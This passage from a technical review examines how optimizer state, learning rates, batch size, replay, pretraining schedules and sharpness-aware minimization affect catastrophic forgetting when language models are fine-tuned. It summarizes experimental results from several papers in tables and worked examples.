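After 32 steps the results were more consistent. In all six Adam runs, three each for Pythia and SmolLM2, the old-task loss averaged over the three reset points was lower with the history cleared. The mean reduction was 0.127 for Pythia and 0.267 for SmolLM2. In Pythia, the gain came entirely from answer mass, which improved by 0.227 while confusion got worse by 0.100. Accuracy over the full vocabulary rose by 6.3 points, but accuracy between the two old answers hardly changed.

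For Pythia, most of this gain disappeared when Ruscio and colleagues compared copies that had learned the new task equally well. The reset copies' old-task loss was only 0.026 lower at a new-task loss of 1.0, and 0.004 higher at a new-task loss of 0.75. The first steps had been matched in length, but later steps still differed, and much of the apparent retention probably reflects different progress on the new task.

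These results give little support for using resets to protect against forgetting. A reset between stages removes the inherited first moment, which did almost no harm, but does not stop the optimizer from accumulating the new-task gradients that caused the harm. Repeated resets during the new stage would clear those accumulated gradients, but the Pythia results suggest a small benefit at best when runs are compared at equal new learning. A developer considering repeated resets should also compare them with lowering the learning rate. Neither this experiment nor the 405-million-weight test isolates the effect of an inherited second moment with β₂ = 0.999, the longest-lasting part of Adam's state.

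A model still forgets when its optimizer stores no gradients. Ruscio and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on the same two tasks with four optimizers. For each optimizer, they chose the learning rate from three candidates using a score that counted both new learning and forgetting. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Optimizer for both tasks | Rise in old-task loss | Final new-task loss |
|---|---|---|
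| Adam | 1.63 | 0.53 |
| Adam with β₁ = 0 (no stored gradients) | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| SGD with momentum | 1.08 | 0.74 |
| SGD | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Removing the first moment's memory from Adam reduced forgetting on average and slightly reduced new learning, but the reduction in forgetting came entirely from one of the three seeds. Forgetting was somewhat worse in the other two. SGD's results ranged from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 2.57, so three runs are too few to rank the optimizers. Results for SmolLM2 were similar, with an average rise of 0.49 under SGD and 0.83 under Adam at nearly equal new-task loss.

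Models trained with SGD retained the most in the small-network experiments and the least in the GPT-2 experiments, and the SGD results here may help explain the difference. As in the small networks, these models learned both the old task and the new one with SGD, and they again retained comparatively well. This fits the idea that SGD does poorly mainly when it takes over from another optimizer, although these models had also been pretrained before they learned the old task with SGD.

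### AdEMAMix and a much longer memory

If gradients five steps old can do harm, storing gradients for thousands of steps might seem a bad idea. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, found the opposite in pretraining. Their optimizer keeps Adam's two moments and adds a third average, which decays very slowly:

```
m₂ ← β₃m₂ + (1 − β₃)g
w ← w − η (m̂ + αm₂) / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw
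```

The slow average usually has a decay factor β₃ of 0.9999, which gives it a half-life of about 6,930 steps. The constant α, usually between 4 and 10, sets its weight in the update. Raising Adam's β₁ that high does not work, because the optimizer then responds too slowly to recent gradients. With two averages, the optimizer can respond to recent gradients and still use old ones.

To measure forgetting, Pagliardini and colleagues trained a model with one batch left out of the training data. They then repeated the run from various checkpoints, inserting the batch at a chosen step, and tracked the difference in loss on that batch between the runs with and without it. With AdamW, the loss dropped sharply just after training on the batch and then rose quickly. With AdEMAMix, the drop was less sharp, but the loss rose more slowly and the batch still had a larger effect at the end of training.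 With both optimizers, the models retained batches from late in training better than earlier ones.

One simple explanation is the slow average of gradients that AdEMAMix keeps. In AdamW, a batch's gradient makes up 10 percent of the first moment when it arrives, and half of that share is gone seven steps later. In AdEMAMix, the gradient also enters the slow average with a weight of 0.01 percent, and 90 percent of that weight remains after 1,000 steps. The optimizer therefore keeps adjusting the model to fit the batch long after processing it, somewhat like replay with a stored gradient instead of stored text.

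This need not contradict the harm that Ruscio and colleagues found, because the two experiments measured retention of different data. Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether a model retained a batch whose own gradient was in the optimizer's memory, while all the other batches came from the same corpus. Ruscio and colleagues tested whether a model retained an old task while the memory filled with gradients from a different task. Old gradients can help a model retain the data that produced them and still make it forget other data. A gradient's age also matters, because it was computed at earlier weights and becomes less accurate as the weights change.

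A long memory of past gradients is most likely to cause trouble when the data changes suddenly, which Pagliardini and colleagues list as a limitation. An AdEMAMix state carried into fine-tuning would keep pushing the weights toward fitting the pretraining data for thousands of steps. That could protect old abilities, slow new learning, or damage the model if the stored gradients no longer suit the changed weights. Their forgetting test uses only one corpus and doesn't show which effect would be largest.

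Losing the state also matters more for an optimizer with such a long memory. When Pagliardini and colleagues switched from AdamW to AdEMAMix partway through pretraining, with the slow average starting at zero, the loss rose slightly and then fell below that of the AdamW run. Because AdEMAMix doesn't correct the slow average for starting at zero, the average builds up gradually and doesn't cause the full-length first step that Adam takes after a reset. Switching from AdEMAMix to AdamW discards the slow average, and this made performance worse. Old state disappears within 1,000 steps with the AdamW settings of Ibrahim and colleagues, but 90 percent of AdEMAMix's old slow average would remain after that many steps.

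## The learning rate during fine-tuning

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to protect a model's existing abilities. Part of that protection comes from learning less of the new task, but a lower rate often reduces forgetting even when the model learns the new task equally well.

### Same fit, different weights

For example, this can happen in a model with two weights, u and v, whose output is the product uv. Suppose the weights start at u = 2 and v = 0, and the new task requires an output of 1. Many pairs of weights give that output, and the pair that plain gradient descent reaches depends on the learning rate.

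| Learning rate | Output after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Steps to get within 1% | Final u | Final v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.60, 0.58, 1.16 | 7 | 1.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 | about 100 | 2.06 | 0.49 |

Both runs end with a perfect fit. If the old loss depends only on u and is lowest at u = 2, the high rate causes more than eight times as much forgetting, because the damage grows with the square of the distance. The difference comes from a simple rule. If r is the current error (the output minus 1), each step changes the weights so that

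```
u² − v² ← (u² − v²)(1 − η²r²)
```

At the high learning rate, the output overshoots the target and swings back, and each swing shrinks u² − v². At the low rate, u² − v² stays close to its starting value of 4, because the shrinkage per step scales with η². Training at a tenth of the rate takes about ten times as many steps, but each step shrinks u² − v² by only about a hundredth as much.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trained a larger network of this kind, with 100 such products. The old and new tasks shared some features. The network lost many of the features that only the old task needed when it was trained with large steps, but small steps let it fit the new task while keeping more of them.

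They had seen an effect in OLMo 1, a language model with 1 billion weights, and built this network to check how general it was. For each of the first 100 steps of fine-tuning OLMo 1, they evaluated the model at several points between the weights before the step and the weights after it. They measured drift as the average angle between the main directions of the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which is zero if nothing has changed. Moving further along a step lowered the new loss with diminishing returns, while drift grew in proportion to the distance.

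Suppose a step of length α lowers the new loss by α − α²/2 and causes a drift of α. A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, so the model drifts 1.05 units per unit of improvement. A step of 1 lowers it by 0.5, so the model drifts 2 units per unit of improvement. If drift accumulates from step to step, the run with long steps drifts almost twice as far to reach the same loss.

### Four 1B models at equal training loss

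For their main experiment, Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. They used AdamW without weight decay and a batch size of 256. The learning rate rose over 20 steps and then stayed constant, so differences in schedule could not affect the comparison. Each run continued until the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving or the run reached 30,000 steps. They measured retention as average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

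All four models lost accuracy at every learning rate. At the same training loss, runs with higher rates had lower accuracy on the old tests and more drift in their activations. The size of the accuracy gap appears only in plots, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The runs' ranking by drift emerged early in training, before their losses differed much.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It matches runs by loss on the training data, which a model can lower by memorizing examples, so it doesn't show which rate gives the best assistant for a given amount of forgetting. Also, only the fine-tuned models answered the old tests in a chat format, which may explain part of the overall drop but shouldn't favor one learning rate over another. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, the models lost accuracy quickly at the start and then stayed at about the same level.

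### A fivefold cut on medical calculations

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) report results for a more practical task in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, on three models at two learning rates. The training data was about 10,000 medical calculations, such as computing a patient's stroke risk score. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of math, coding and following instructions.

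| Model | Medical score, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Medical score, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | General ability, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General ability, 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.8 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.1 | 55.9 | 26.6 | 67.3 |
| Average | 55.8 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 69.2 |

On average, models trained at the lower rate scored 2.4 points lower on the new task and 31 points higher on general ability than those trained at the higher rate. Gemma scored higher on both at the lower rate. Lin and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its medical score alone, as many developers would, so these aren't the best trade-offs available at either rate.

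The training data affects how low the learning rate must be. In classifying online shop products, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ did about as well as 1 × 10⁻⁶ when the example answers contained only the label. The lower rate was clearly better when the answers also included reasoning. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, because such tokens produce large updates and a label alone contains few of them.

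With LoRA, the scale c of the added matrices also affects the size of the change to the weights. When *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA runs on Qwen3-8B, only five beat the original model on every test, old and new. Four of the five used a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and four used a small scale.

### Published comparisons rerun with new settings

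If the learning rate matters this much, some methods may have seemed to prevent forgetting only because researchers compared them with badly tuned supervised fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues tested this by rerunning experiments from two papers. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In SDFT the model also writes its own answers, but the target probabilities for each token come from a slowly updated copy of the model that has the example answer in its prompt.

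In the supervised runs, Joshi and colleagues changed only the learning rate and the batch size. The table shows their reruns of the comparison with reinforcement learning, on Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion weights. The new task was either MMLU (general knowledge questions) or IFEval (following precise instructions). Each cell gives the change in the new-task score, then the change in the average score on five other tests, both averaged over three runs.

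| Model and new task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, new settings | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The new settings eliminated forgetting in the first row and reduced it by 94, 89 and 81 percent in the other three. The models also learned more on MMLU but somewhat less on IFEval, so reduced learning may account for part of the improvement on IFEval.

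A rerun of the comparison with SDFT had a similar result. It included the tool-use runs on Qwen2.5-7B, where one extra correct answer came with a 9-point loss of old ability. Supervised fine-tuning lost 10.7 points on the old tests at the higher rate and 1.4 at the lower rate, while SDFT lost 0.6. Joshi and colleagues also trained the model on chemistry questions and then on tool use. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 32 to 16 in the second stage was enough for the model to keep its chemistry ability.

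They then tuned both methods for retention as well as new learning. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for supervised fine-tuning, and twice as many combinations for SDFT because it has an extra setting. They kept the combination with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in old ability.

| New task (Qwen2.5-7B) | Supervised: gain | Supervised: old ability lost | SDFT: gain | SDFT: old ability lost |
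|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Even after tuning, supervised fine-tuning gained less than SDFT on the bar exam. Among settings that lowered old ability by at most 3 points, the best supervised run gained 7.3 points and the best SDFT run gained 18.5. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates on all three tasks, which matters to a developer who can do only a few runs. But it still needed tuning for retention, because high enough rates caused severe forgetting with SDFT too.

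At the highest rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer, including tests of refusals, and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. The models may therefore have kept much of their knowledge but become worse at producing a usable answer. The difference in scores also suggests that the multiple-choice tests of Rofin and colleagues may understate the losses caused by a high rate.

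Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that a developer could check without testing old abilities. Neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights moved clearly separated runs that forgot a lot from runs that forgot little. This fits the curvature formula, in which the direction of a weight change matters as well as its length.

### Whether reinforcement learning still forgets less

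The reruns show that the original comparisons greatly exaggerated the gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also refute the claim that a model must train on its own answers to learn without much forgetting. The 8B model learned MMLU from answers written by the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and lost nothing on average.

The 1B models still forgot less with reinforcement learning, and on MMLU they also learned more, so these results do not show that the two methods are equally good. Joshi and colleagues ran reinforcement learning at only one setting per task, so better tuning might improve its results too.

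They also did not rerun the comparison in *RL's Razor*, which is harder to attribute to poor tuning. That paper trained dozens of Qwen2.5-3B models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, varying the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new and old abilities. The new tasks were math, chemistry and tool use. Reinforcement learning left old abilities nearly unchanged as the new score rose, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them considerably, most of all when the new task was math. The chemistry result is hard to reconcile with that of Joshi and colleagues, whose supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on old tests, although their model was larger and their old tests were different.

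*RL's Razor* offers an explanation consistent with both findings. It measures how far fine-tuning shifts the model's output probabilities on the new task, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In a small image network, this shift accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method produced it. In the language models, it accounted for 71 percent. Reinforcement learning tends to produce a small shift because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning can do as well if its example answers are close to the model's own. In the image network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the shift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A lower learning rate may also keep the shift small, but nobody has tested whether this explains the results of the reruns.

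Some researchers now test the methods they compare against at several learning rates. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, tests SDFT at five or six rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ before comparing it with a new method. This helps avoid comparing the new method with a poorly tuned baseline, though the paper runs the new method only once.

### Batch size and the number of steps

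Joshi and colleagues changed the batch size together with the learning rate, so their reruns don't isolate either one. With a fixed number of passes through the data, the batch size determines the number of steps:

```
steps = passes × examples / batch size
```

In the 8B run on MMLU, the new settings cut the learning rate to a fifth and the batch size from 128 to 16, which gave eight times as many steps. The sum of the learning rates over the run, which roughly caps how far Adam can move any weight, rose by 60 percent. The model learned more and its forgetting vanished, so the benefit did not come from a lower cap on movement. In the 8B run on IFEval, the learning rate fell to a tenth and the number of steps rose only fourfold, so the sum fell by 60 percent. That run lost the most new learning.

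A separate sweep on Qwen2.5-7B supports this reading. Below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, the model generally learned at least as much with a batch size of 16 as with larger batches, without forgetting more. Adding a third pass through the data at a low rate slightly improved results on the chemistry questions, but two passes at a higher rate improved them more.

Chen, Razin and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in runs that trained models on their own correct answers. Cutting the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the models fell short on the new task even after ten passes over the data instead of two. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning has to trade off performance on the new task against forgetting. The later reruns suggest this conclusion was too strong, although those reruns used a different set of example answers.

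Larger batches sometimes improve retention. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer on 40 data points and found that larger batches reduced forgetting, up to a batch size of about 10. Small batches give noisier gradients, and the noise could do more harm when the problem is this small or the learning rate is too high for the noise to average out.

### Diminishing returns and replay

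Lowering the learning rate eventually stops reducing forgetting. In the two-weight example, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.01 removes most of the forgetting, but lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 changes the final u only from 2.057 to 2.058 and takes ten times as many steps. Once the steps are small enough, training follows a smooth path, and smaller steps only make it follow that path more slowly.

*Forgetting in Language Models* reports an experiment on models of 6 million weights, which were pretrained on English web text at several learning rates and stopped at the same English loss. They were then fine-tuned on Spanish at several rates, again to the same loss. The models forgot the least English when the pretraining rate was high and the fine-tuning rate was low. Below a certain fine-tuning rate, reducing it further increased the number of steps in inverse proportion but did not improve retention.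 The pretraining rate matters because it affects the sharpness of the model that fine-tuning starts from, which the next section covers.

A theorem by Lin and colleagues has the same shape. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task and a step size λ, it limits forgetting to at most

```
k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ
```

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and data. Lowering the step size shrinks the second term but leaves the first. This is only an upper limit, so it can't predict how much a model will forget, but it is consistent with some forgetting remaining at any rate.

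Replay can remove much of the remaining forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* adds a second term to the training loss that penalizes changes in the model's predictions on old text. If a step damages those predictions, the penalty's gradient pushes the weights back in later steps. Without replay, the training loss doesn't measure the damage. In the English and Spanish experiment, models trained with replay at a high learning rate reached the target Spanish loss much sooner, without the forgetting that the high rate otherwise caused.

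A language model can generate text similar to its training data, so replay doesn't require the original data. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct does this when its prompt contains only the marker for the start of a text. When researchers fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, penalizing changes in its predictions on the generated text almost eliminated forgetting. Another model's public pretraining data worked equally well with that penalty. But ordinary training on that data, without the penalty, caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn it as well.

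A model also needs spare capacity to learn something new without forgetting. A 6-million-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight, could not learn Spanish without losing English, even with replay. Larger models and models trained on less data could learn Spanish and retain English.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that replay greatly reduces forgetting, measured as loss on general web text. The claim that replay makes high learning rates safe has less support, because it comes from experiments on models with 6 million weights and was not tested in the Verilog experiment.

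### Training time and under-learning

A run with a low learning rate takes longer to reach a fixed level of new learning. In the range where returns have diminished, halving the rate doubles the training time with no benefit. Finding a good rate also takes extra runs, each of which has to be tested on old abilities. Joshi and colleagues used a simple search that needed 4 runs per task instead of the full search's 21. It starts from the smallest batch size, lowers the rate if old abilities fall by more than 2 points, and raises it otherwise. On chemistry and tool use it found the same settings as the full search, but on the bar exam its choice was 2.7 points worse on the combined score.

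If the length of the run is fixed instead, a low rate can leave the model undertrained. This is a particular problem when the new data contain facts the model has never seen. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The table shows accuracy on new questions about these invented authors and the average change on four general tests.

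| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: old tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Standard rate | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Low rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Rate adapted to loss (FINCH) | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The low rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the models made only 41 and 55 percent of the gain they made at the standard rate. On the medical calculations, a low rate reduced the gain only slightly. The original models already assigned high probability to most tokens in those example answers, so there was less to learn.

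An undertrained model can do worse on old tests than one trained at a higher rate. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 math problems with long written reasoning. Before training, the model scored 64.2 percent on IFEval. After one pass through the data at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, its score was lower, and results outside math were weaker still at a smaller rate. After eight passes at 5 × 10⁻⁵, it scored 68.9 percent on IFEval.

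Ren and colleagues found that many scores fall early in this kind of training and then recover. At first the model imitates the length of the reasoning but not its substance, so it writes very long, unproductive answers. A low learning rate prolongs this phase, so a short run can end before scores recover. Scores also fell broadly, including on math, after too much training (16 passes over the data at a constant rate of 10⁻⁴).

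FINCH, the method in the last row of the table, tries to avoid the cost of a low rate by using one only when the loss is high. If L is a running average of the loss on the new data, the learning rate is

```
η = min( η_base / √(L + ε), 0.00005 )
```

where η_base is a setting to tune and ε prevents division by zero. Before it reaches the cap, the rate at a loss of 4 is half the rate at a loss of 1. Prashant and colleagues derive this from a limit on how much a single step of SGD can raise the old loss:

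```
C₁η√L + C₂η²L
```

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term explains why steps at high loss are riskier, but not why a low constant rate should help. Halving the rate halves that term at each step but doubles the number of steps, so its total stays about the same. Only the second term's total falls with smaller steps.

The idea fits the finding by Rofin and colleagues that runs at different rates diverge early, when the loss is usually highest. It may also explain why FINCH learned so much more than training at the low constant rate, since FINCH's steps grow as the model learns. However, Prashant and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its new-task score, so the standard runs in the table don't show the best retention that ordinary fine-tuning could achieve.

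## Learning-rate schedules in pretraining and later forgetting

The learning rate in pretraining can affect how much a model forgets in later fine-tuning, because it helps determine how sharply the pretraining loss curves around the final pretrained weights. Someone who downloads a model can choose a low learning rate for fine-tuning, but the curvature at the start of fine-tuning depends on how the developer pretrained the model.

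### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

Most pretraining runs lower the learning rate again at some point after warmup. Under a cosine schedule, the rate starts to fall as soon as warmup ends, and follows half a wave of the cosine function:

```
η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) (1 + cos(π (t − W) / (T − W)))
```

Here t is the current step, W is the last step of warmup and T is the last step of the run. The final rate η_min is usually between zero and 10 percent of the peak rate η_max.

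The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. If the decay starts at step S and follows a straight line, the rate after warmup is

```
η(t) = η_max                                        up to step S
η(t) = η_max − (η_max − η_min) (t − S) / (T − S)    after step S
```

With a final rate of 10 percent of the peak, a cosine schedule falls to 55 percent of the peak halfway between the end of warmup and the end of training, and to 23 percent at the three-quarter point. A WSD run that decays over its last tenth is still at the peak rate at both points. WSD also lets developers decide late in training when to stop, whereas a cosine schedule requires them to fix the training length T in advance. WSD is useful for research on forgetting because all of the decay happens in one short phase, which makes a change in the model during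 that phase easy to see.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

Interest in schedules grew out of a surprising result about the length of pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining run of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. It also did worse on several tests of reasoning and common sense, and its overall performance was about the same as that of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. For each checkpoint, they used the fine-tuning learning rate that gave the best AlpacaEval score.

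They use the term catastrophic overtraining for cases where, beyond some point, more pretraining makes the model worse after later changes to its weights. It did not appear in every case. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its scores on that task kept improving with more pretraining, although it lost more on some of the old tests. They also saw no overtraining in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

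The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints had seen more data and also had a lower rate. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, giving each run its own cosine schedule that ended at zero. They then fine-tuned the models on ten datasets. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, models with more pretraining forgot more, measured by perplexity on web text. In the 30-million-weight models, the distance the weights moved depended on the fine-tuning rate but hardly at all on the length of pretraining, so the longer-trained models forgot more for about the same amount of movement. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights also did more damage after longer pretraining.

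A two-layer linear network in their paper shows how this can happen. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first, and learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If someone then adds random noise of size γ to every weight of a network of width d, having learned that feature raises the expected damage from the noise by 2dγ²σ, which is 2σ when d = 100 and γ = 0.1. With these values, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 9 and adds 6 to the damage, so the noisy network's expected loss still falls by 3. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 but adds 2 to the damage, so the noisy network's expected loss rises by 1. Once training reaches features this weak, more pretraining improves the clean network but makes the noisy one worse.

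### How a falling rate could make a model sharper

Rofin and colleagues argue that learning-rate decay causes overtraining by making the model sharper. The idea comes from how gradient descent behaves on a loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies w by (1 − ηh), so w settles if h is below 2/η and swings back and forth in growing jumps if h is above it. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 therefore raises the curvature limit from 2,000 to 20,000. In experiments with plain gradient descent on neural networks, sharpness tends to climb to this limit and then hover there, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

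The limit of 2/η does not apply directly to language models because their training uses small noisy batches and AdamW, which rescales each weight's step. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that language models behave this way. They looked for the pattern in the public pretraining checkpoints of five models. Finding the exact sharpness of models this large takes too much computation, so they added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. This estimate closely tracked the largest curvature in a model with 14 million weights, where they could compute that curvature exactly.

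Sharpness rose over pretraining as the learning rate fell. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, used a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. In both, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and climbed steeply once the rate began to decay. The decay may have caused the rise, but developers often change the data mix near the end of training too, which could also explain it.

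*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares models that differ only in their schedule. The models had 1 billion weights and were pretrained on the same data, with either one of three decaying schedules or one that held the learning rate at its peak after warmup. The estimated trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights, ended two to three times as high with decay as without.

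Rofin and colleagues also ran a comparison of this kind but did not find the effect. They continued pretraining SmolLM3-3B from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate decaying to zero over the second half. They found similar sharpness estimates in both runs, which if anything fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that their substitute for the original data disturbed it.

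### From sharpness to forgetting

Rofin and colleagues tested whether forgetting follows the same pattern by fine-tuning successive pretraining checkpoints on Anthropic-HH for 500 steps and measuring the drop in accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. At high fine-tuning learning rates, the drop was larger for later checkpoints. In SmolLM3-3B, it rose suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to decay, which is also when sharpness rose. The drift in the model's activations during fine-tuning followed a similar pattern, staying level across checkpoints from the constant-rate phase and then rising sharply.

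In individual fine-tuning steps, starting from a later and sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the fine-tuning rate. A full step was more likely to overshoot the lowest loss along its path, and it caused more drift. All of these comparisons hold the fine-tuning rate fixed, so they don't trace a learning-forgetting frontier. A lower rate might suit the sharper checkpoints better and remove part of the difference.

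Researchers have measured increases in both sharpness and forgetting as the learning rate decays. Rofin and colleagues say they can't claim that the decay causes the rise in sharpness, because their evidence for that link is correlational. The idea that sharpness then causes forgetting is an inference from the timing and the curvature formula.

Their conclusion that decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining also seems at odds with the small-model results of Springer and colleagues. Those runs all ended at a rate of zero, yet the longer ones produced more fragile models. This may be because longer runs spend more steps at low rates. At the batch size used in those runs, a run of 4 billion tokens takes about 2,800 steps at less than a tenth of the peak rate, and a run of 128 billion takes about 90,000. The extra steps would give sharpness more time to grow after the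 limit has risen, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### Training for flatness

If sharpness causes forgetting, a pretraining method that reduces sharpness should produce models that forget less. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested three such changes: a higher peak rate, a shorter decay and an update rule called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Each SAM update has two steps:

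```
1.  g = gradient at w          w′ = w + ρ g / ‖g‖
2.  g′ = gradient at w′        update w using g′
```

The program first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient at that point, returns to the original weights and updates them with this gradient. Watts and colleagues passed the gradient to AdamW, so they compared AdamW with and without the extra step.

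The two-weight model with output uv shows why this favors flat solutions. Where the output is 1, the largest curvature of the squared-error loss ½(uv − 1)² is u² + v², which is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1). With very small steps, ordinary gradient descent keeps the difference between u² and v² constant, so it stops at the first solution it reaches. While some error remains, a SAM update shrinks this difference, moving the weights toward (1, 1). Large gradient descent steps also shrink it, which suggests one reason a high pretraining learning rate might have a similar effect.

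Watts and colleagues pretrained OLMo-style models of three sizes on web text: 20 million weights on 4 to 64 billion tokens, 60 million on 12 to 192 billion, and 150 million on 15 to 120 billion. They chose the learning rate that gave AdamW the best pretraining loss and reused it for SAM, so the comparison favors AdamW. They then fine-tuned every model with AdamW on up to 10 million tokens from each of five datasets: StarCoder (code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (math), Tülu 3 (instructions) and MusicPile (text about music). For each dataset, they tried dozens of learning rates and plotted the learning-forgetting frontier. They measured forgetting as loss on held-out pretraining text.

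Across model sizes, token budgets and datasets, SAM gave a better tradeoff than AdamW between loss on the pretraining data and loss on the fine-tuning data. When a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens was fine-tuned on StarCoder, its loss on the pretraining data rose by 0.5 after AdamW pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM, at the same loss on the new data. SAM's advantage on StarCoder grew as the pretraining budget rose from 12 to 192 billion tokens. The advantage was also large on MusicPile, and it was smallest on Tülu 3, probably because that dataset is closest to the pretraining text.

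The SAM models' pretraining loss was the same as the AdamW models' or slightly worse, so a developer choosing by that loss would often have picked the model that forgets more. To check whether SAM helped only by slowing training down, which would be equivalent to stopping AdamW early, Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss. The SAM models still forgot less. On three of the five datasets, lowering the AdamW models' pretraining loss below about 3.43 made their old loss after fine-tuning worse, while the SAM models' old loss kept improving over the same range.

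SAM computes two gradients per update, so it uses about twice as much computation as AdamW for the same number of tokens. Watts and colleagues did not match the two optimizers on computation, but training longer with AdamW would probably not have closed the gap on the datasets where more pretraining was already making the AdamW models more fragile.

### Higher peaks and shorter decays

Developers can also get a flatter model without SAM by changing the learning-rate schedule. Watts and colleagues pretrained the 60-million-weight model on 192 billion tokens with peak rates from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. A peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the frontier on StarCoder kept improving up to the highest rate. This agrees with the result for the 6-million-weight models, which forgot the least English when their pretraining rate was high and their fine-tuning rate was low.

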